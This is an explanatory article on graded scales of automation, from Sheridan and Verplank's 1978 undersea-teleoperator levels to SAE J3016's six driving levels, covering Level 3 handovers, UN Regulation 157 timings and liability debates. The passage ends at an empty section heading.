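# Autonomy levels: how graded scales of automation shape regulation, liability and public expectations

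## What autonomy levels are and what they are used for

An autonomy level, also called a level of automation, is a numbered or named grade for how a person and a machine divide a task. Engineers have drawn up scales of such grades since the 1970s. The best known is SAE J3016, a standard for road vehicles that SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued in January 2014. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), runs from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation).

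The most important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, in which the system steers, controls speed or does both while a driver constantly supervises it. At Levels 3 to 5, an automated driving system performs the entire driving task while it is engaged.

Regulators have written these levels into vehicle rules, lawyers argue over them after crashes, and carmakers use them in advertising. More recently, researchers have proposed similar scales for AI agents, which are systems that take a series of actions towards a goal using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Other scales measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary.

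### Four meanings of one number

"Level 3" sounds like a single fact about a car. In practice people use the number to express four different things:

- what the system can do;
- how its designers meant the system and the person to divide the work;
- what the operator has permission to delegate to it;
- who answers for harm.

SAE International defines its levels only by how the human and the system divide the work of driving. A level describes the role the manufacturer designed the system to play, so it stays the same whatever happens on the road. Levels are "assigned, rather than measured", because no set of tests could conclusively establish one. A feature designed for Level 5 remains Level 5 even when it encounters a road it cannot handle. A Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 while a test driver supervises it from behind the wheel. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep still has the role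 of standing by to take over.

The sleeper is assigned a role but cannot perform it. The meanings also diverge in less dramatic ways. A manufacturer may restrict a system to certain roads for business reasons, even though the system could cope with others, so the design understates the capability. Or a country's traffic law may forbid the driver to watch a film that the design allows for. *Beyond Levels of Automation* (2024), a paper on human-machine systems, stresses that capability, authority, control and responsibility should be consistent with one another. This means that nobody should be held responsible for a task without both the permission and the means to do it, and the worst mismatch is when a person is held fully responsible for a task the machine does entirely.

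### One trip through a traffic jam

Mercedes sold a Level 3 system for traffic jams called Drive Pilot, which German regulators approved at the end of 2021. It worked at up to 64 km/h on congested motorways, in daylight and good weather, where detailed maps existed, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 in *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026). These were its operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it for.

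Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that Mercedes left its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, out of the new S-Class in January 2026, and that BMW, citing weak demand, is not offering its own on the facelifted 7 Series. But Level 3 is still a legal category, governed by *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which is the source of the timings below. The original version of the regulation covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version covers speeds up to 130 km/h.

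The commuter starts by performing the whole dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, and watching for and responding to events, but not choosing the destination. When traffic thickens on the motorway, the commuter switches the system on. The regulation allows the system to start only if the driver is belted in and available, it has detected no fault in itself, its data recorder works, and the road has a physical barrier between directions and no pedestrians or cyclists.

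The system now performs the driving task, and the commuter becomes the fallback-ready user, who need not watch the road but must take over when asked. "Fallback" is the response required when the system can no longer perform the driving task. The commuter is responsible for it at Level 3, whereas a Level 4 system must be able to do it alone. The car checks for at least two signs in the last 30 seconds that the commuter is still available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If it does not detect them, it gives a warning and, after 15 seconds at most, prompts the commuter to take over.

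Even without a request to intervene, SAE International expects the fallback-ready user to notice an evident failure, such as a burst tyre pulling the car to the left, and to step in. It does not expect the user to notice a less obvious one, such as missing glass in a side mirror.

When the traffic clears, the car is about to leave its operational design domain, so the system issues a request to intervene, which the UN regulation and British law call a transition demand. This begins the handover, the passing of control between system and person. "Control" here means performance of the driving task. J3016 avoids the word because "actual physical control" can have a legal meaning that has little to do with the engineering one. However, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a British government page, describes the activated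 system as being "in primary control of the vehicle".

When the system asks the driver to take over, any film on the car's own screen must stop. The system keeps driving, and it must escalate the warning within four seconds. It may hand over control once the driver takes hold of the wheel and it has confirmed that the driver is attentive, for instance by checking that they are looking at the road ahead or the mirrors. A driver holding the wheel can also override the system by steering, braking or accelerating.

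This commuter is slow to respond, so the system begins what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. It can begin ten seconds after the request at the earliest, or at once if there is a severe failure. In ten seconds at 60 km/h, the car covers about 167 metres. The system then turns on the hazard lights and brakes, normally no harder than 4 metres per second squared, so a car travelling at 60 km/h needs at least another four seconds to stop. It stops in its lane or, if it can change lanes safely, somewhere better. The aim is a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot continue.

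Responsibility could change hands at several points along the way.

| Moment | Who performs the driving task | What people could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The driver engages the system | The system | Whether responsibility passes to the manufacturer, and whether engaging it here was sensible |
| A tyre bursts, with no request | The system, until the driver steps in | Whether the driver should have felt the fault |
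| The system issues its request | The system | Whether the request alone returns responsibility to the driver, and whether it came in time |
| Ten seconds pass without a response | The system | Whether the delay is the driver's fault or something the designers should have expected |
| The driver takes the wheel late | The driver | How soon a person fresh from a film should answer for the driving |
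| The car stops in a live lane | Nobody | Who pays if another vehicle runs into it |

J3016 does not settle these disputes, and it classes the last stop differently from the UN regulation. The regulation makes stopping for an unresponsive driver compulsory and part of the system's job. J3016 calls it a "failure mitigation strategy", a vehicle function that lies outside the levels and that a Level 3 car may or may not have. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the level alone whether the car will stop by itself if the driver never responds. Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan, two automation researchers, have criticised the Level 3 definition as a source of risk for drivers and manufacturers. They offer a method for designing a better request, according to a summary by Flemisch, Abbink and Itoh.

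### Kinds, ranks and requirements

SAE International classes its levels as nominal, which means they sort features into kinds, as blood groups do for blood, instead of ranking them on an ordinal scale like exam grades. Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3, more sophisticated or due to arrive later. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 system that handles open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to engineer. The level doesn't reflect that difficulty because it mostly describes roles, so an accurate description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 must also include its operational design domain. SAE also rules out fractions such as "Level 2.5", which would blur who is supposed to do what.

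The word "nominal" is only partly accurate, because the levels rank features by how much the machine takes on. Classifying a feature means asking whether it steers or controls speed, does both, also watches for events and responds to them, also performs the fallback, and finally works without a restricted domain. Each step up shifts something from the person to the machine. Numbering the levels from 0 to 5 does nothing to discourage readers from taking them as a ranking of quality too.

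Standards can also be descriptive, supplying terms for what exists, or normative, setting requirements that a product can fail. J3016 is descriptive and, in its own phrase, "technical rather than legal". An engineer may use it to conclude that a feature is not Level 4, but not that the feature is "unsafe" or "non-compliant". UN Regulation 157 is normative, so a car that waits six seconds before escalating its warning does not comply. If a legislature attaches a duty to "Level 3", however, that descriptive term becomes normative even though the standard has not changed.

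### Three kinds of liability

"Who is responsible?" can be three different legal questions. Under criminal law, the state can punish a person or company for an offence. Under negligence law, those who failed to take reasonable care must compensate the people they harmed. Under product liability law, a manufacturer or seller must pay for harm caused by a defect in a product's design, manufacture or warnings.

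A single crash can raise questions of both criminal and civil liability, with different answers. In *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law*, Widen and Koopman (2023) imagine an automated car that runs a red light and kills someone, or speeds badly enough to commit a felony without ever asking the driver to take over. They object that the industry is thinking mainly of civil claims when it calls existing law sufficient. For negligence, they propose a legal fiction in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* that would let a court treat the system as a "Computer Driver" and hold it to the care expected of an attentive, unimpaired human.

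The handover complicates this, because the person may be at fault too. In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023), Widen and Koopman argue that existing law gives courts too little guidance when a system is designed to leave a human partly responsible for safety. They want a statute that defines four operating modes (testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional) and sets explicit rules for when responsibility passes from machine to person. Without such rules, they fear, the complexity of the interaction could defeat deserving claims. Robertson, in *Litigating Partial Autonomy* (2024), has more confidence in existing law, at least for driver assistance, and sees product liability as a route to shared responsibility. The two positions are fairly close, because a claim can be available in principle and still produce slow results that vary from state to state, which is Widen and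 Koopman's complaint.

### Three uses of a level

Lawmakers use levels to define which systems a rule covers. UN Regulation 171 sets minimum safety requirements for driver control assistance systems, which the text on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, identifies as SAE Level 2. This is one of the intended uses of J3016, but it is awkward because the manufacturer assigns the level. Where a rule's scope depends on the level, a company's account of its own intentions helps determine which rules apply to it.

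SAE International lists four purposes for the levels: clarifying the driver's role, settling the scope of laws and standards, providing a framework for technical specifications, and making communication clearer. Allocating blame is not among them. Yet a commentary from the Eno Center for Transportation (2017) referred to the SAE levels "and the corresponding assignment of liability", as though the levels also assigned liability. Carmakers reason similarly when, as Robertson describes, they argue that driver assistance requires constant human oversight and that the driver is therefore fully responsible when it fails. Because the premise is about design, the legal conclusion needs its own argument, for instance about whether the company's marketing had encouraged drivers to trust the system more than they should.

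Developers also use levels to tell the public what to expect. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016, treats a developer's statement of a level and an operational design domain as "a promise to the public". It describes the levels from the user's point of view. At Level 3 you may have to drive to stay safe, whereas at Level 4, in a car you can drive, you may have to drive to reach your destination but not to stay safe. A Level 4 traffic-jam system might still prompt its user to resume driving when the road clears, but if the user slept through the request, the car would stop safely. The public needs to know both the level and the operational design domain. An advertisement for Drive Pilot that mentioned Level 3 but omitted the restriction to daylight traffic jams at up to 64 km/h would have told a buyer very little about when the car could drive itself.

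## Scales of automation before self-driving cars, 1978 to 2012

The first widely influential scale of automation came from research on underwater robots. In the 1970s commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate, and nobody could yet build a robot that did their work unaided. Thomas Sheridan, William Verplank and their colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) looked for a way to have a computer handle short stretches of work on the seabed while a person on the surface planned, watched and stepped in when needed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed what was known about controlling such machines and set out ten ways for a person and a computer to divide the work of making a decision.

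### Ten ways to divide a decision

| Level | Who works out the options | Who chooses | Who starts the action | What the computer tells the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Person, who leaves the execution to the computer | Nothing about the choice |
| 2 | Computer helps | Person | Person | The options |
| 3 | Computer helps | Person | Person | The options and one suggestion |
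| 4 | Computer | Computer | Person, who may decline | The action it has chosen |
| 5 | Computer | Computer | Computer, if the person approves | The action it has chosen |
| 6 | Computer | Computer | Computer, unless the person stops it | The action, in plenty of time to stop it |
| 7 | Computer | Computer | Computer | What it did, always |
| 8 | Computer | Computer | Computer | What it did, if the person asks |
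| 9 | Computer | Computer | Computer | What it did, if it decides the person should know |
| 10 | Computer | Computer | Computer, if it decides to do the job at all | As at Level 9 |

The steps between levels change different things. Across Levels 2 to 4, the computer takes over listing the options and then choosing one. At Level 6 it no longer needs the person's approval and acts unless the person vetoes the action. From Level 7 up, the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ almost entirely in how much it reports to the person. SAE's driving levels have no equivalent of these last steps.

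The table applied to one elementary decision at a time, so the grade depended on the decision chosen. To unscrew a nut with the MIT laboratory's robot arm, the operator placed the gripper on the nut and started a stored program. The arm turned the gripper half a revolution, pulled outwards and measured the resistance. If the force exceeded a set value, the nut was still on the bolt, and the arm turned it again. The decision to remove the nut was Level 1, because a person made it and left only the execution to the computer. The computer decided whether to turn the nut again, so that decision was Level 7 or higher.

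The 1978 report also distinguished sharing control, where person and computer work on the same task at the same time, from trading it, where they take turns. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) later applied the distinction to cars. A handover between car and driver in a traffic jam is an example of trading control.

Later authors reworded the scale. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) reprints a version from 2000 in which the computer at Level 1 "offers no assistance", whereas in 1978 it still carried out the work. PetroWiki, an encyclopedia for petroleum engineers, stays closer to the original and leaves the "actual operation" to the machine. At the highest level, the original computer decided whether to inform the person, while in the newer wording it acts "autonomously, ignoring the human". These changes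 make the scale appear to run from no machine involvement to no human involvement. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) traces the history of autonomy levels for AI agents back to the undersea scale.

### One number or four

The human-factors researchers Mica Endsley and David Kaber wanted a scale for work as varied as flying, air traffic control and manufacturing. Engineers had usually assigned a task either to the person or to the machine. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) covers the levels in between as a way to keep operators involved. It splits work into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and defines ten levels, each with a different division of these functions between person and machine.

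| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
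| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

The order of the middle levels is debatable because it depends on whether losing control over the options counts for more than losing control over the choice. From Level 6 to Level 7, the person regains sole charge of the choice but can pick only from the computer's list. At Level 8, the person can add to the list again but has no say in the choice.

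*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) graded four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The old ten-point list suits deciding and acting, and *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a review of farm robots, applies it to those two. Acquisition needs its own description. In *Algorithms in the court*, a survey on the fairness of automated judicial decisions, a computer at the low grade of acquisition gathers and displays information and offers to filter it. At the full grade, it gathers, filters and prioritises information without displaying any of it.

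An airliner's collision avoidance system shows the difference. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, estimates how soon they will come too close and, if necessary, recommends a manoeuvre such as a climb, which the pilots traditionally fly by hand. On the 1978 scale that is Level 4, because the computer selects an action and a person carries it out or declines. A cruder system that recommended one manoeuvre would also be Level 4, even if the crew had to type in the positions of other aircraft themselves after hearing them over the radio.

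| Function | Collision avoidance system | Version with typed positions |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High | Low |
| Analysing it | High | High |
| Deciding | 4 out of 10 | 4 out of 10 |
| Acting | 1 out of 10 | 1 out of 10 |

The single number leaves out the first row, which determines how the crew could be misled. The automatic system cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and pilots who rely on it may have no other sign of that aircraft. Pilots using the typed version know which aircraft they have entered, but they may mistype a height.

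Parasuraman and his colleagues meant the model as a design procedure. As *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* describes it, a designer picks a provisional level for one function and considers how it would affect the operator's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills. The designer adjusts the level until those effects are acceptable, then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be. The designer then repeats the process for the other functions.

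### The person left to monitor

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had explained why such problems arise in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper that drew mainly on industrial process control and flying. She argued that designers automate because they regard operators as unreliable, yet leave them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

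People are bad at both monitoring automation and taking over when it fails, for reasons that have little to do with diligence. Research on vigilance had found that even a motivated person cannot watch a display where little happens for much more than half an hour. An alarm can alert the operator to problems, but someone must then notice if the alarm fails. Manual skill fades without practice, so a once expert operator may be a beginner by the time the machine fails and the plant is likely to be behaving strangely. An operator who has not been controlling the process also lacks an up-to-date sense of its state. Bainbridge noted that operators in manually controlled plants would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

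She predicted that the problem would get worse as automation succeeded. The first operators of automated plants had learned their skills by hand, but their successors would not have that experience. The most successful systems, which rarely needed intervention, would therefore need the greatest investment in operator training.

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions for a car with one of five levels of help from an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialised field: no help, advice only, action with the person's consent, action unless the person vetoed it, and full automation. When the system failed and participants had to decide alone, those who had worked under full automation took longer than those who had worked manually. The intermediate levels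 reduced the loss of awareness. People under full automation had perceived the basic facts about as well as the others but understood their significance less well. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to a shift from actively working on a problem to passively receiving the answer. If they were right, making drivers look at the road is only a partial remedy, because it ensures that they perceive the situation but not that they understand it.

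The 1999 experiment by Endsley and Kaber gives mixed support for intermediate levels of automation. Thirty people performed a simulated control task under the different levels, and the automation occasionally failed. Automating implementation improved performance most while the automation worked, but hampered recovery when it failed. Results were worse when the person and computer generated options together than when either did so alone. Sharing a function kept people involved but also gave them more to do.

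The broadest evidence is *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), in which Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments. They ranked conditions by "degree of automation", which rises with higher levels and with the automation of later functions. More automation improved routine performance and, less consistently, reduced workload, but it worsened awareness and performance after a failure. The harm was most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. Adaptive cruise control already selects actions, although SAE International classes it as Level 1, two levels below the first at which the driver may stop supervising.

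It is unclear how far these results apply to experienced professionals. Kaber himself later questioned the evidence behind the models. In reply, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that the field should move away from "constrained artificial situations" and described a frustrating gap between what the models predict and what happens in real operations. The 18 experiments are good evidence that the trade-off exists in simulated tasks, but much weaker evidence of how large it would be in a particular control room or car.

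### Why the Pentagon's advisers rejected levels

By 2012 the American armed forces had spent considerable time and money studying levels of autonomy for drones and other unmanned vehicles. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed many of these studies. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), concluded that the studies were "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process" and in some ways counterproductive. In a briefing, *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*, the co-chairs Murphy and Shields (2012) advised the department to "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy".

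The task force thought the military underused proven functions such as automated take-off and landing. But it argued that planners had misread Sheridan's levels, which were meant to describe how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment in a mission. Planners treated the levels as steps of increasing difficulty, assumed that a vehicle stayed at one level for a whole mission, and turned the scale into a development schedule.

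A mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and each can divide the work between person and machine differently. A drone may hold its altitude automatically while a person examines every image it sends. It is then at two levels of automation at once, as the nut-turning arm was, and the division may change again for landing.

According to the Defense Science Board, development schedules based on levels also directed money to the wrong things. Programmers pursued the computer functions required for the next level and neglected the displays that would let operators confirm what the machine was doing. The resulting designs were brittle and needed extra staff to compensate. The board added that no machine is fully autonomous, any more than a soldier is, but that the top of the scale encouraged commanders to fear machines beyond anyone's control.

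It proposed replacing levels with three ways of examining a design. The first is to ask whose work the automation supports, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander. The second is to ask how the division of labour changes between the start, the main part and the end of a mission. The third is to ask what the designers give up in exchange for a benefit. For instance, a system tuned for the best result in expected conditions may cope poorly with surprises. The proposal had some effect, since *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a Pentagon briefing, opened with it.

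The task force relied on programme reviews and expert judgement, and did not compare projects that used levels with similar ones that did not. The 1978 table alone makes its diagnosis of the misreading convincing. Its claim that levels caused the brittle designs is less well supported, because the task force also blamed the rush to get equipment into combat, and either could have left operators overworked and with bad displays.

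### Designing for interdependence

Scales of automation focus on which tasks to give the machine, usually based on what it can do alone. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, who worked on teams of people and robots, objected to this focus. *Coactive Design* (2014) examines how each party depends on the other during the work. Its method lists the parts of a task and notes for each who could perform it, who could help, and what the helper would need. Those needs become design requirements. The parties must be able to observe each other's state, predict each other's actions and redirect them when necessary.

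A robot may be able to grasp a valve but sometimes misjudge where the handle is. A level records whether the robot grasps autonomously. Johnson's method would record that a person can spot the error on camera, so the robot should display its estimate of the handle's position before it moves, and accept a correction. This makes the team more reliable without changing the robot's ability to act alone.

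This critique is not wholly independent of the Pentagon's, since David Woods sat on the task force and then co-wrote *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013) with Bradshaw, Johnson and Robert Hoffman. Others reached similar conclusions by different routes. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), a study of software for extracting information, also advises designers to support interdependence. Shneiderman calls the ten-level scale "mind-limiting" because its single dimension implies that more automation must mean less human control. He wants high levels of both. For example, a camera can focus and set the exposure automatically while the photographer frames the picture and decides when to take it. Such a camera has no natural place on a single scale from human control to automation.

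Defenders of levels reply that the scales list options, and that critics have misread them as a design plan. The scales showed engineers arrangements they might not have considered when the only choice seemed to be between a person and a machine, and the four-function model added the drawbacks of each for the people involved. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes the debate in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, which opened with Kaber's doubts. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, answered that adjusting the trade-off model could address some of Kaber's concerns about its usefulness in design. Endsley argued that the level of automation remains a key part of designing autonomy.

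The defence is fair to the original authors, and the two methods can work together. An engineer could choose an arrangement from the scale, then use Johnson's questions to work out what the display must show. But the defence does not help anyone who needs to use the scale to decide which arrangement to choose. Sheridan conceded this in his comment on Kaber's paper, where he wrote that turning such taxonomies into ready tools for system design is difficult, perhaps impossible.

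## How driving automation came to have six levels, 2012 to 2021

In 2012, the year the Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy, a German project group published levels of automation for cars. The group, which worked for the Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt), had to determine whether German law could accommodate cars that took over more of the driving. It needed names for such cars before it could discuss them, so it defined five grades by what each left the driver to do.

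In May 2013 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, issued five levels of its own in a preliminary policy statement for state governments that were considering laws on automated vehicles. A task force at SAE International reviewed both documents, talked to both organisations and published J3016, with six levels, in January 2014.

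| Division of work | BASt | NHTSA (2013) | SAE J3016 (2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person does all the driving | Driver only | 0, no automation | 0, no automation |
| The system steers or controls speed | Assisted | 1, function-specific automation | 1, driver assistance |
| The system does both and the person supervises | Partially automated | 2, combined function automation | 2, partial automation |
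| The system drives and the person takes over when asked | Highly automated | 3, limited self-driving | 3, conditional automation |
| The system drives in some conditions and can reach a safe stop alone | Fully automated | 3 or 4 | 4, high automation |
| The system drives wherever a person could | No equivalent | 4, full self-driving | 5, full automation |

The scales largely match in the first four rows, but they use similar terms for different levels. BASt's "highly automated" corresponds to SAE Level 3, while SAE's "high automation" is Level 4. "Full" has three meanings. For BASt, it meant the system could stop safely by itself if the driver did not take over, even if it worked only on motorways. For NHTSA, it meant the vehicle could drive an entire trip with nobody available to take over. SAE reserved the word for a system that works wherever a person could drive.

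### Why SAE built on the German levels

The task force wanted definitions that described what systems do without setting requirements for them, built on existing work, and were useful to lawyers and journalists as well as engineers. In the 2016 edition of J3016, SAE International explained that BASt's levels came closer to this than NHTSA's. It objected that NHTSA had mixed descriptions with requirements, graded whole vehicles, and included features that do not automate driving. Electronic stability control, for example, intervenes briefly during a skid but does not change the driver's job, so a car with no other automation is at SAE Level 0.

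These are reasonable objections to a technical vocabulary, but NHTSA was advising state governments, which register whole vehicles. BASt's levels also had a legal origin, although SAE insists that its own are "technical rather than legal". The German group drew its boundaries where the driver's task changed, because its legal analysis depended on those changes. This may be one reason legislators later found the SAE levels convenient.

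SAE kept BASt's five grades, renamed some of them, defined supporting terms such as "dynamic driving task", and added Level 5. In the 2021 edition, SAE explains the extra level with the example of someone who cannot drive, perhaps because of poor eyesight. A low-speed Level 4 vehicle confined to a city centre can take this person around the centre, but not to a relative's village. Only a Level 5 vehicle would meet all the needs that an ordinary car meets for someone who can drive, so SAE considers it wrong to call the city vehicle "fully automated". OICA, the international carmakers' association, also adopted the BASt levels and added a sixth.

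Level 5 still allows some limits. Within its region of the world, the system must be able to drive anywhere and in any road conditions that a typically skilled person could reasonably manage. It may pull over and wait during a white-out snowstorm. It may also stop at the American border and still be Level 5, if the reason is legal or commercial rather than technical.

That last allowance is hard to apply. In the same edition, SAE accepts that a manufacturer may choose an operational design domain for business reasons, and a feature with a limited domain is Level 4 at most. Two cars could then have the same geographic boundary but different levels, depending on why their makers chose it. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) note that the difference between Levels 4 and 5 is open to discussion even among experts.

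### The revisions of 2016, 2018 and 2021

The six levels have kept their numbers and basic boundaries since 2014. Most of the changes concern the rules for applying them.

In September 2016 SAE largely replaced the term "driving mode" with "operational design domain". A driving mode was a type of driving, such as merging onto an expressway or moving slowly in a traffic jam. An operational design domain can also include the weather, the time of day, a geographical boundary and the presence of lane markings. SAE also clarified that the levels cover only systems that perform part or all of the driving task on a "sustained" basis, which excludes systems that intervene only momentarily.

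The June 2018 edition was the first to state that levels are nominal and not ordinal. This changed the emphasis from 2014, when SAE advertised "categorical distinctions for a step-wise progression through the levels", according to *Automated Driving*, a summary of the first edition in the trade magazine OEM Off-Highway. The 2021 edition keeps the newer statement but still lists the step-wise progression among SAE's improvements to the BASt levels.

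SAE prepared the April 2021 edition with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which published a technically equivalent text as ISO/SAE PAS 22736. According to SAE International, the joint working group had members from nine countries. The group's main task was to clarify the difference between Levels 3 and 4. Under the 2016 text, a Level 4 system could also issue a "request to intervene", although it did not need a response. The 2021 edition uses that term only for Level 3, so a Level 4 car's prompt to resume driving no longer counts as one.

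The working group also had to account for people who help a car from a distance. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, gave an example in a 2021 interview with SAE International. A double-parked vehicle blocks a driverless car's lane in a city, and the car would have to cross a double yellow line to get past. If someone in an operations centre steers it around the obstacle with a joystick, that is remote driving, and the car is Level 3. If the person sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself, that is remote assistance, and the car is Level 4, though a passenger might notice no difference.

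*SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for the standard's tenth anniversary, describes this as part of a wider shift from a technical vocabulary to one that includes human roles. The lists of users support that description. In 2016 SAE distinguished drivers, passengers, fallback-ready users and dispatchers, who put driverless vehicles into service. By 2021 it had added remote assistants.

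Some smaller changes could matter in a dispute. In 2016 a Level 3 system was supposed to issue its request early enough for "a typical person" to respond appropriately. In the 2021 text, the time must be sufficient for "the fallback-ready user". The older phrase gave an external standard, whereas the newer one leaves open whether the designer must allow for an unusually slow user. SAE also removed the word "safe" from its description of drivers at Levels 1 and 2, who had previously intervened to maintain "safe operation of the vehicle". The deletion suits a document that sets no requirements, but makes it less useful to anyone looking for a standard of care.

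Another revision is under way. In June 2023, ISO marked the 2021 edition, a joint document with SAE International, for revision. Germany's standards body lists its successor as a project begun in August 2023 and now at committee draft, an early stage at which national experts comment. The British catalogue describes the 2021 edition as "Current, Under Review". None of these entries shows a published replacement, so the 2021 definitions are still the ones to use.

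No better scheme is obvious. BASt itself published a simpler one for the public in 2021, with three modes called assisted, automated and autonomous driving. Kim and colleagues held a three-hour workshop with seven experts from universities, government bodies and the car industry, and also reviewed other schemes, media reports and owners' manuals. They concluded that J3016 needs updating but that proposing a clearly better taxonomy is "far from straightforward". Seven people are too few to represent the industry, but the difficulty they describe is real, because engineers need terms precise enough to separate a joystick from a set of instructions and most drivers do not.

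### The definitions of 2021

The driving task in the table below has two parts. One is steering and controlling speed. The other, which SAE calls object and event detection and response, is noticing something, such as a pedestrian, recognising what it is, preparing to react and reacting.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who performs the fallback | Is the domain limited? |
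|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 2, partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 3, conditional driving automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user, who then becomes the driver | Yes |
| 4, high driving automation | System | System | System | Yes |
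| 5, full driving automation | System | System | System | No |

A Level 2 system detects some things itself, since it must detect lane markings to follow a lane and the car in front to keep its distance. But it cannot recognise or handle every event, so the driver has to do the rest. "Driver" in the column on who watches the road therefore means the person responsible for noticing everything.

The entries are also minimums. A Level 3 system may sometimes be able to perform the fallback, but SAE still assigns that role to the user because the system cannot always do so.

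Level 0 includes more technology than its name suggests. Automatic emergency braking belongs there because it acts only for a moment. Conventional cruise control can hold a set speed for hours, but it is also Level 0 because it does not react to anything on the road. Adaptive cruise control is Level 1 because it slows down for the vehicle ahead.

### Classifying two motorway features

SAE International classifies a feature by asking a series of questions. The table applies them to two features that a driver might use on the same stretch of motorway.

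| Question | Lane centring with adaptive cruise control | Motorway system that asks for help |
|---|---|---|
| Does it steer or control speed on a sustained basis? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it do both at once? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it also do all the watching and responding? | No, so it is Level 2 | Yes |
| Does it also perform the fallback whenever necessary? | Does not arise | No, so it is Level 3 |
| Is it limited to certain conditions? | Does not arise | Does not arise |

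Adaptive cruise control keeps a gap to the vehicle ahead, and lane centring steers continuously to hold the car in its lane. Each alone is a Level 1 feature. When both are on, the system steers and controls speed at the same time, which makes the combination Level 2. If the driver switches lane centring off, the car returns to Level 1.

The classification is no higher than Level 2 because the driver still has to deal with whatever the system misses. Wendling gives the examples of a car that suddenly cuts in and an object that falls off a lorry. Letting drivers take their hands off the wheel does not change the level. General Motors' Super Cruise allows this and is still Level 2. General Motors does not guarantee that the system will always warn drivers when something goes wrong, so a camera checks that they are paying attention.

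Product names are an unreliable guide to these answers. Kim and colleagues place "lane keeping assistance" at Level 1 and say it helps keep the car centred. J3016 uses that name for a momentary correction that lies outside the driving automation levels, and calls the Level 1 feature "lane centering". If specialists use the same name for different functions, a buyer comparing brochures is unlikely to tell them apart.

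The motorway system gets a "yes" to the third question because its designers intend it to handle everything that normally happens within its domain, including emergencies. If the car ahead brakes hard, the Level 3 system must brake too, since a person who is reading cannot do it in time. Wendling points out that it makes no sense to hand over the driving when seconds count. The system makes a request to intervene in cases such as a crash scene it cannot get around, a failing radar sensor or the approaching end of the motorway. It must then be able to keep driving for at least several seconds.

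The fourth question produces the most borderline cases. Suppose the system can pull onto the hard shoulder and stop when nobody responds to its request to take over. It cannot do this on a bridge without a shoulder, so it still depends on the user there and is Level 3. SAE does not allow the manufacturer to call it a "partial" Level 4 system, even if it can stop safely in almost every place it is likely to go. It would become Level 4 if it could always reach a minimal risk condition within its domain. Only then would the last question matter, and the system would still not be Level 5 because it works only on motorways.

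### Rules that matter in later disputes

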